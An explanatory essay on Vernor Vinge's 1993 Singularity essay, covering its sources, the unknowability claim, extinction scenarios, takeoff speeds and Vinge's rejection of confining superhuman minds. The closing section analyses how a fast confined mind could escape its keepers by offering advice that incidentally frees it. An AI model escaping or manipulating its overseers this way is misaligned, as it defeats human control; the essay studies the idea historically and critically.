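# Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity essay: its warnings about unknowable outcomes and the confinement of superhuman minds

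## What did Vinge's 1993 essay say, and what did it build on?

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is an essay by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge argued that people would soon create minds more intelligent than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He did not believe that anyone could prevent this or keep such minds confined, and he thought human extinction was one possible result. The essay did much to popularize "the Singularity" as a name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and later writers on AI risk have returned to many of its questions.

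### The occasion and the three texts

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it, and a volunteer group at Lewis organised it as a forum for speculative ideas. NASA's catalogue record for *Vision 21* (1993) describes the aim as interdisciplinary thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted keynote speakers who had contributed to two different fields. Vinge spoke alongside the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality. Other participants wrote about fusion power for spacecraft and the colonisation of the Milky Way, so a forecast of superhuman minds was less unusual there than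 at most engineering meetings.

During the panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said "competing against us", and Moravec agreed, saying that humans would no longer be competing and would live in retirement on taxes paid by fully automated companies. Nobody expresses alarm at this in NASA's transcript.

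The essay exists in three versions. The fullest is in the NASA proceedings, and Vinge also put it on his own website. A shorter version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), appeared that winter in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. It lacks the abstract and its flat prediction that the human era will end, as well as a passage on the dream of a perfectly obedient superhuman servant. Vinge added notes to the shorter version in 2003, and *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, includes them. The most important note distinguishes a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades and leaves people time to plan. The 1993 texts do not draw this distinction, although they lean towards a hard takeoff.

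### The Singularity, four routes to it and a date

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Rapid progress alone would not qualify. He thought that without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

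Vinge argued that once minds better than ours drive progress, it will speed up. Those minds can also design still better minds, and each round should take less time than the one before. He supported this with a comparison from evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to try each variation out in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. The comparison makes an acceleration plausible but doesn't show how long it would last. On that point, Vinge said only that he saw no reason why the acceleration should not feed on itself.

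He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

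Only the first is AI in the usual sense. The others start from people, and Vinge called enhancing them to reach superhuman intelligence "intelligence amplification", or IA. Having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed.

Landis asked the panel about a possible objection to the first route, that designers cannot build something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge replied that "design" was too strong a word. Programmers of very large systems already set up the parts, let them run, watch what works and do more of it. He said the makers of an intelligent machine would not understand the result any more than parents fully understand their children.

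Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The evidence for these dates was less precise than the dates. Vinge cited an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. But some participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed,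 in which case the computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, those two guesses differ by about 46 years.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the 1993 essay had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which was that people might have enough computing power and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, hardware that doubled every two years would improve software by only a fixed amount each time, and there would be no runaway improvement. He still called his predicted window reasonable.

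Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman mind, but as of December 2026 his wider window has four years left. AI systems now outdo specialists at some very demanding intellectual work, including mathematics, though the runaway Vinge described has not happened.

### Von Neumann, Good and the *Omni* column

Vinge did not present the idea as new. The earliest source he quoted is *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In it, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Both men would have known the term from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity.

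Vinge introduced this sentence as a paraphrase of von Neumann and added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". The obituary does not fully support that, because Ulam summarized the conversation in his own words and did not say which of them chose the word. Vinge was right, however, that the passage concerns ordinary technical progress and not superhuman minds. It does not mention thinking machines, and just before it Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science, so the subject was how far human life could change.

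The idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

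Good attached a condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because people would have to trust the machine before they could control it, and a machine that was not already docile would have no reason to give honest advice. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition. Vinge included it but omitted the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. According to Barrat, Good thought humanity faced problems, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve. Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

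Vinge complained that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a fair criticism of the passage he quoted, in which Good raised the problem of control in a subordinate clause and went on to describe the machine as an invention that serves its inventors. But it goes too far as a criticism of Good in general. In the same paper, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* records, Good also said that the explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable way", which is close to Vinge's own position. Six years before the 1965 paper, Good (1959) had written in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how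 the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Vinge did not cite that report and may not have known it. When he reread the 1965 paper for his 2003 notes, he called it even more insightful than the part he had quoted, though what struck him was Good's interest in partnerships between humans and machines.

The essay's third source was Vinge's own earlier work. He recalled in 2001 that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words on the subject in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, in its entry *Singularity*, lists it as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. Vinge wrote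 in the column that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world passes far beyond human understanding. He already saw the effect in science fiction, where a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

This is the unknowability claim, that humans cannot foresee or understand what happens after the Singularity. Vinge repeated it for years. According to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he told *Wired* in 1995 that he chose the word "Singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The claim fits poorly with the 1993 essay, a good part of which describes what might come after the Singularity.

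### Weak and strong superhumanity

How far such a mind would surpass ours depends on what "more intelligent" means. Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity, a distinction absent from the *Omni* extract and the passage from Good. A weakly superhuman mind is of human quality but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the figure he used elsewhere in the essay, those years would pass in about nine hours, and the result would presumably still be only a very experienced dog. In the NASA text, he allowed that the answer might be different if someone had first cleverly rewired the dog's mind. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind, but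 that the best guesses about life after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

The example shows that speed cannot always make up for a difference in kind. It does not show that any mind could exceed ours as ours exceeds a dog's, and at the symposium Moravec gave a reason to doubt this. Landis had asked why machines that learn should become smarter than people and not just faster. Moravec answered that a faster version of a mind like ours would be smarter, because people with enough paper and pencils can already work through almost arbitrarily large problems and are limited by time. Landis objected that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if Einstein had needed fifty years for it. If Moravec was right, humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and further gains in intelligence come from speed and memory. Vinge gave no argument against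 this in the essay. He said only that the difference between weak and strong superhumanity "appears to be profound" and that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. Weak superhumanity is the more modest assumption because it requires only a human-level mind and faster hardware.

Neither term specifies what a superhuman mind would want. The extropians, a transhumanist movement that welcomed radical technological change, held some of the most enthusiastic early discussions of the Singularity. The movement began in California in the late 1980s around the magazine *Extropy* and later an email list. Such debates often depend on whether one accepts the benevolence inference, the step from "it will be far more intelligent" to "it will therefore be good or kind". In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the name "orthogonality thesis" for the opposing claim that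 almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### The order of the argument

After defining the Singularity, Vinge asks whether it can be avoided. He concedes that it may never happen if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle is right that machines cannot think, or if the brain is far more powerful than most people suppose. But he argues that if it can happen, it will, because any country or company that holds back lets another get there first. He then rejects a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and use their results safely.

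Having ruled out both prevention and confinement, Vinge asks how bad the outcome could be. He names human extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. But people still set the initial conditions, and small actions at the start can have large effects, so he considers intelligence amplification as another route, hoping it will be safer. In the last part, he supposes that everything goes as well as anyone could wish and asks what the best outcome would be. He sees a problem even then, because a person who lived forever would have to keep growing mentally and might end up with little fellow-feeling for their original self.

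## How uncertain, and how bad, did Vinge think the outcome would be?

Vinge thought that nobody could predict what would follow the Singularity, and that it might be terrible. These views are in tension, because someone who cannot predict an outcome has no obvious grounds for fearing it. He still held both in 2007, though by then he had qualified the first in debate with the extropians and had come to think that the danger depended largely on how fast the change came.

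### Why nobody could see past it

Vinge took his first evidence from his own field, science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and they could once set their wildest futures millions of years away. More and more of them, he reported, felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, and not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to beings beyond the human. He expected other arts to have the same problem, and had heard comic-book writers worry about how to achieve spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

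In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that novelists had tricks for denying that superhuman machines were possible, or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He had used one himself in the novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Hal Finney (1998), who wrote on the extropians' email list, recalled that the novel's characters miss the Singularity because they are in stasis, and that the Singularity leaves the world mysteriously empty of people. The reader gets only hints about the cause, which seem to point to telepathy-like technology and a group mind.

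All this is good evidence that the Singularity is hard to write fiction about, but a forecast, unlike a novel, doesn't need characters whose motives a reader can follow. *Re: The Singularity*, a post on the same list, distinguished being unable to predict the future from being unable to imagine it. People in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, and science-fiction writers expect to be wrong. On this reading, Vinge worried that people would be unable to imagine any possibilities at all. The wall doesn't establish that much, because Vinge and his colleagues imagined plenty of possibilities. At the USENIX computing conference in April, Vinge (2005) estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had post-human or transhuman players in the background. But the writers could not tell which possibility was right, or show a superhuman mind from the inside.

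His second ground was an analogy to the rise of humankind. He wrote that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the Singularity. At the Accelerating Change conference in September, Vinge (2005) also considered the printing press, agriculture, fire and the beginning of life on Earth, but decided that the rise of humans among the animals was perhaps the closest. He wanted something stronger than an invention like the printing press, which changed what people could do but which a printer could have explained in an afternoon to a scribe from the century before, whereas nobody can explain a stock exchange to a chimpanzee. He compared his guesses about the period after the Singularity to a tadpole speculating on wetlands management, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called such events as unimaginable to people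 as opera is to a flatworm.

These comparisons illustrate the claim more than they support it. They hold only if superhuman minds will differ from ours in kind, which Moravec had disputed at the symposium. They also assume that humans are in the flatworm's position. Many of Vinge's critics denied this, and humans can at least reason about things they do not fully understand.

Near the end of the essay, Vinge gave a more specific reason. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Such minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. People predict each other largely by assuming stable individuals. A contract depends on the signer still existing when payment is due, and a prison sentence depends on the prisoner being the same person who committed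 the crime. If minds can merge and split, it is unclear who owes the money. Vinge thought this would make the new era strange even if people managed the transition well.

An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on the size of the gap in intelligence. But it is also a fairly detailed forecast about minds that Vinge called unknowable. In 1998, he conceded that several of his reasons for thinking superhumans unknowable depended on assumptions about what they would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems, and he apologised for this.

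Vinge made that concession in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and the discussion then moved to the extropians' email list for two weeks in September. He found it interesting that unknowability drew the most criticism, because in the past people had mostly doubted that human-level machines were possible. In reply, he distinguished a strong form of the claim from a mild one. The mild form was that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable, and he still thought this very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" for the strong form, though his intuition favoured it. He had also begun to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part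 of a superhuman is not much deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". That goes a little too far, since Vinge had stopped defending the strong form of the claim but still believed it. He did, however, explain the word "singularity" in a mild sense, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, even if nothing becomes infinite.

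### Extinction, and what might be worse

Vinge wrote that the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad" if people could neither prevent nor confine it. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility but gave no mechanism for it. The nearest he came was to cite Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that, given all it could do, perhaps governments would simply decide that they no longer needed citizens. Rulers have had to keep their subjects alive partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Anything that does those jobs better removes that reason, and citizens could then be in danger even if nobody hated them.

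Vinge wrote that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and he asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible, but he expected a post-human world to still have niches for minds of about human ability. They might control devices or run as background processes in the lower functions of a larger mind. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had described the mind as a society of simpler agents, and Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be such a society, with some very competent members. Some of the human-equivalent minds might only process signals, and in the NASA text he called these more like whales than humans. Others might closely resemble people, but with a one-sided dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. These human-equivalent minds might be the closest things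 to humans left.

Vinge did not explain why this could be worse than extinction. The most likely reason is that extinction would end human suffering, while a world full of narrowed, human-like minds could contain a great deal of it, and those minds would be the closest thing humanity had to descendants. He returned to the idea in April 2005, when he said under the heading of "nightmare analogies" that plenty of unpleasant jobs would very likely remain for creatures of about human intelligence.

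The scenario depends on these workers being aware, which Vinge assumed more than he argued. A superhuman engineer might well find a way to process signals without creating anything that could suffer. In his 2003 notes, Vinge wondered whether intelligence requires self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. He was asking whether humanity and its machines could together form one self-aware creature, but the idea is also relevant to his worst case. If awareness accompanies intelligence only at roughly human size, a vast mind might not be aware even though many of its parts were.

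Vinge also compares humans with animals in his reply to Good, where he says that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Rabbits cannot make people work for them. People keep some rabbits as pets, eat others and build roads through the fields of the rest, all for human reasons. Chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, but they have no say in what humans do. So a more intelligent species need not serve a less intelligent one, and can do it great harm without being hostile to it.

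Unlike rabbits, which did not build us, people will build the first superhuman minds or grow into them. Vinge partly addressed this difference, insisting that it gives people some freedom to set the initial conditions. The comparison with animals is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would stay a tool by default, but it doesn't show whether careful makers could influence what that mind wanted.

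### Neither malice nor kindness

Vinge did not take kindness for granted either. The only principle of kindness he discussed at any length was the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered Good proposing and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He could not find the source and asked for help in his bibliography. His internet search had turned up only related writings on how to deal with extraterrestrials. The *Whole Earth Review* version omits the passage, but the text with his 2003 notes restores it.

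Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The ordinary golden rule has an obvious benefit among equals who meet repeatedly. A neighbour who lends his ladder can expect to borrow a drill later, and people soon stop lending to someone who never lends. But a rabbit can neither return a favour nor withhold one, so the reward for treating it well would have to come from some superior that sees how humans behave and treats them accordingly. That superior would need its own reason to do so, presumably the hope of good treatment from something higher still. A mind that was sure nothing stood above it would have no such reason, and every mind below it that could work this out would lose its incentive too.

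Vinge suggested a different use for the rule. He wrote that if humans managed to follow it, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Humans would then be an example of an intelligent species that treated weaker ones well with nothing to gain. The evidence would be thin, because it would come from a single species of social mammal that evolved to care for its young. The human record so far is not encouraging either, and Vinge had just used the human treatment of animals to introduce his worst case.

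Vinge was a little more hopeful about minds with no evolutionary past. In discussing intelligence amplification, he wrote that millions of years of evolution have left humans seeing competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one with violent instincts at its core. In September 2005, he credited a version of this argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Having no evolutionary past would remove one cause of aggression, but it wouldn't make a mind care about people. Evolution also gave humans affection for their children and sympathy with others in pain, and a mind built from scratch would lack those too unless its makers put them there.

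Vinge did not make the benevolence inference, that superhuman minds would be kind because they were intelligent. The phrase "benevolent gods" appears in the 1993 essay in a daydream about perfectly obedient servants, whose benevolence would depend on rules that Vinge did not expect to last. Where he hoped for a benign outcome, he looked to the origins of the new minds, the choices of the people who started the process, or the way the minds dealt with one another, rather than to their intelligence. He was also wary of his own wish to believe. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the Singularity, argued in 1998 that it was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge replied that he wanted to agree, but that many successful ideologies had paired the same two claims whether or not they were true. Still, he never stated anything as general as the orthogonality thesis, and he left open how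 intelligence and goals are related.

Near the end of the essay, Vinge wrote that a world of merging minds fitted many of our happiest dreams from one angle and looked a lot like his worst case from another. He concluded that the new era was too different for the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply, and he saw glimmerings of them in the Meta-Golden Rule and in possible rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

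His argument is stronger for theft, consent and betrayal than for pain. The first three presuppose separate persons, and it is hard to say what they would mean between minds that share their memories, but pain does not obviously require separate persons. A miserable, single-minded worker is badly off however closely it is connected to other minds, and Vinge seems to have relied on that judgement when he put such workers among the bad outcomes.

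### Calling an unknowable future "pretty bad"

If nobody can know anything about what follows the Singularity, nobody can know that it will be bad. Vinge avoided part of this problem by presenting extinction only as a possibility. A person can call something possible as long as they have no good reason to rule it out. But that is equally true of every other outcome nobody can rule out, and Vinge clearly thought extinction deserved more attention than the rest.

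Vinge thought about the future in scenarios, as corporate planners do. In April 2005, he told his audience to work out a variety of credible stories and watch for symptoms that one of them was coming true, rather than trust any single grand projection. In 1998 he had cheerfully admitted that his own conjectures contradicted one another, which he thought natural for scenarios. He could therefore describe a dreadful world and a hopeful one without claiming that either would come about. On the extropians' list, he wrote that the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted", and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

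The word "unknowable" covers several kinds of ignorance, which Vinge never separated. A person may be unsure what a superhuman mind could do, what it would want, or whether anyone could follow its thinking. Someone can have one kind of ignorance without the others. For example, a patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning still knows what the surgeon is trying to achieve, and a hostage may understand every word his captor says without knowing whether the man will shoot.

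Vinge was fairly confident about the abilities of superhuman minds. In 2007, he defined the Singularity in terms of creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He did set some limits in 1998, when he said that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers. He had once suggested that they might attain any goal that humans can state and objectively measure, but he accepted that the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen had found counterexamples.

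Vinge had much less to say about what superhumans would want. He thought they would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people who stayed behind. He wondered whether they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible, but added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on our territory.

The fear of extinction comes from being confident that a superhuman mind would be very capable while not knowing what it would want. If a mind can do far more than people can, and nobody has a reason to think it will care about them, their survival is in doubt even if its plans are easy to understand. The warning could therefore be sound even if the strong unknowability claim is false. Taken literally, the claim would weaken the warning, because people would have no grounds for thinking that such a mind could overpower them. Whether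 people can follow its thinking still matters, because it affects how well they can check its intentions.

### From bacteria to the speed of takeoff

Vinge's later remarks do not move steadily towards either hope or fear. In his introduction to *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Kelly wrote that Vinge believed people would soon be subject to machines, much as animals are now subject to people. Vinge's own answers were narrower. He spoke of the end of the human era and again compared it to the rise of the human race, but did not mention machines ruling anyone.

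Much of Vinge's unease in the interview was about what success would bring. When Kelly asked about his dream in life, Vinge said that he wanted to be a lot smarter and live forever, and that those wishes, precisely defined, might sound like many people's idea of hell. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub quite blue and still shows in a swimming pool, but in the end it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic. Kelly had objected that such growth sounded like birth, and Vinge answered that it was still the end of Kevin Kelly.

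A year later, he wrote his most hopeful piece on the subject, *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), for the British national science-fiction convention. He acknowledged that many people fear the post-human era because they reason from how humans treat animals, and he offered two other models. Bacteria compete and consume one another, but they also exchange genes across very different types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. He called bacteria a library of some four billion years of solutions. Companies compete too, but very few of the participants die, and the losers' knowledge can often survive.

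From these models he imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, with shifting boundaries. Large minds would form to work on a very hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of only human size. The losers of a competition would keep taking part. Such a world would still be frightening, because it would undermine the notion of a persistent self, but "it need not be a cruel world".

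This hope rests on how the competition works and does not require the competitors to be wise or good. But both models describe only those who take part in the exchange. Bacteria share genes with other bacteria. An unaltered human on a slow connection would be at the edge of Vinge's network, and he did not explain what such a person could contribute. One of his own examples is less comforting. Strictly anaerobic bacteria, he noted, lost the open surface of the planet almost two billion years ago, when free oxygen poisoned their atmosphere. Other microbes had produced that oxygen as waste, so the harm required no hostility. Anaerobes still live in airless niches, but the ones on the surface died.

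In September 1998, Vinge ranked his scenarios by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very hard takeoff first, and expected it to come from "fine-grained" distributed systems, which are made up of many small networked processors. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one compound creature, which Vinge thought would probably bring a very gentle takeoff. Although he considered a very hard takeoff most likely, he hoped for a slow transition, which he wrote in his replies to Hanson's commentators would be "ever so much safer".

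Those replies also explain how extinction might happen much more clearly than the 1993 essay does. Two states run military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever succeeds first wins permanently. They spy on each other with increasingly good technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which they take very big risks. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event". By contrast, he thought that war with existing weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. In his 2003 notes, Vinge added that the rivals might surrender all human control and judgement to some very destructive goals. In this scenario, the danger begins when people, out of fear, hand over control before checking what they are giving it to.

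By 2003, Vinge thought that the value of foresight and planning might depend on whether the takeoff was hard or soft. In the notes, he allowed more than a century for a soft takeoff. By April 2005, he had cut his estimate for a hard takeoff from a few hundred hours to a few days or even hours, and his estimate for a soft one to years. That September, he put a hard takeoff at perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and said that people might argue about when a soft one had begun and ended. Bostrom later divided takeoffs into three speeds, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of his scheme, lists as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A takeoff of a few hundred hours, or about two weeks, would fall between moderate and fast.

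A section of the September talk describes hard takeoff as "a Very Bad Thing". It would come like an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning, and it might begin with an innocent experiment, a marketing coup or the climax of an arms race. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful if the takeoff was soft. In April, he had mentioned that there might be time to plan and "time to create good feeling with the new entities".

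A slow takeoff, even one that lasts a century, could still end with minds that are indifferent to humans. But it lets people notice their mistakes while they still have the power to correct them. This matters a good deal on Vinge's view, because he admitted that he did not know what the right guiding nudge was, and anyone who doesn't know that needs more than one try.

Despite these worries, Vinge called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future in both of his 2005 talks and again in 2007. He meant that if civilisation escapes nuclear war and the other disasters in *Our Final Hour*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, a Singularity is more likely than any future without one. He was not predicting that it would go well, and in September 2005 he immediately added that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic.

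Vinge had also become more pessimistic about the other dangers since the *Wired* interview. In 1995 he told Kelly he increasingly thought that we see no alien civilisations because they had become too weird to interact with. Three years later, he thought self-destruction was a better explanation, and he suspected that the 1990s were only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available.

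In a 2007 talk for a seminar series on long-term thinking, Vinge said that such thinking was impractical almost by definition in a Singularity future, so he spent the evening on futures without one. He considered a golden age with a high standard of living for everyone, but thought it much less plausible than a "Wheel of Time", in which huge disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and the worst of them could kill everyone on Earth. He also thought a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War very plausible. His main advice for these futures was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, though he stressed that he was not offering them as a way to escape the Singularity.

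## Why did Vinge think a superhuman mind could not be locked in?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge briefly rejected Eric Drexler's idea that people could make use of a dangerous mind by confining it and taking only its answers. He argued that a mind that thinks far faster than its captors would find some advice to give them that would set it free. This is a good argument against confining a mind while still consulting it, but it doesn't prove that confinement is impossible.

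### What Drexler proposed

According to Vinge, Drexler saw superhuman machines as a threat to the human status quo but thought that people could confine them and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Vinge cited Drexler's 1986 book without a chapter or page, and his paraphrase fits Drexler's writing on nanotechnology better than his writing on AI.

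Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, was mainly concerned with assemblers, hypothetical machines of molecular size that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. An assembler that copied itself without limit could cause a disaster, so he wanted whoever developed the technology first to isolate it while people learned to control it. Because simple replicators would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape, he wrote that "containing them seems no great challenge". People could experiment in sealed laboratories that let out information but no dangerous machines. Their inventions would go through a public safety review before anyone used them outside.

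This is close to the plan Vinge described, in which people examine the results before using them. But Drexler's laboratories would hold machines with no more cunning than a bacterium. Unlike a mind, such machines cannot use an information channel to influence whoever is listening.

Drexler wrote that preventing the theft of assemblers would be a greater problem than containing them, because it meant playing against "intelligent opponents", by which he meant human thieves. He also warned that no fixed wall would withstand large-scale, organised malice. In Vinge's case, the intelligent opponent is the superhuman mind being confined, so it is already inside the wall.

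For AI, Drexler relied more on design than on confinement. He expected an AI system to have many parts, some suggesting actions and others rejecting them on ethical grounds, which he compared to a conscience. If the parts overlapped and differed in design, they could catch one another's errors, much as critics in science reject bad ideas. Whole machines would check one another as branches of government do, and human institutions with similar safeguards would guide their development. He concluded that people could probably make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards".

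Speed was one of his reasons for hope. AI systems that could think a million times faster than people would "have more time for second thoughts", and automated engineers working at that rate could make a million years' worth of progress on defences in a single year. Vinge used the same ratio but asked how that speed would help a mind working against its keepers.

### The prisoner and the jailers

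Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had "little doubt" that, over years of their own subjective time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". In the *Whole Earth Review* version, he replaced this wording with "a way to escape".

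The NASA wording is better because it explains how the escape would happen. The jailers ask the prisoner for help, and they free the prisoner themselves as a side effect of using it to do something they already wanted to do. Similarly, a company might follow a consultant's plan for a new computer system and find afterwards that only the consultant can run it, even if the system works exactly as promised. "A way to escape" could just as well mean a weak lock, which a better engineer could fix, but engineering can't remove the jailers' wish for good advice, which is why they have a prisoner at all.

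To convert between the two clocks, one multiplies the time outside by a million. One second for the jailers is then about eleven and a half days for the prisoner, and longer periods work out as follows:

| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | 10 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | About 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | About 57,500 years |

So Vinge's "period of years" would take only minutes of the jailer's time. If the jailer types a question and comes back five minutes later, the prisoner has had about ten years to think about the answer. If the jailer then needs an hour to read the answer and write back, the prisoner waits 114 years.

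The whole escape may take much longer than a few minutes, because the jailers still read at a human pace, argue with one another, order parts and go home at night. Ten exchanges of an hour each take ten hours, however much time passes for the prisoner. If it advises them to build a factory and the factory takes two years, it has to wait two million years of its own time for the factory to open. Its speed helps with preparation. It can spend a decade of its own time on one message, think through every objection a jailer might raise and throw away thousands of drafts, so it should need only a few messages to get out.

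The waiting could also harm the prisoner. Vinge remarked that a weakly superhuman mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He didn't explain this, but later in the essay he wrote that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. The prisoner would live through three thousand years in about 26 hours of outside time. On that estimate, if the jailers took three days to consider its first piece of advice, it might no longer be fit to give a second. The jailers' slowness therefore gives them some protection in the case Vinge described, though the prisoner could avoid the problem if it could sleep, slow itself down or grow, and a strongly superhuman mind might not have the problem at all.

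The jailers also own the hardware, so they could slow it down to reduce the million-to-one ratio. But a slower machine would take longer to answer, and a less cautious rival might run its own at full speed.

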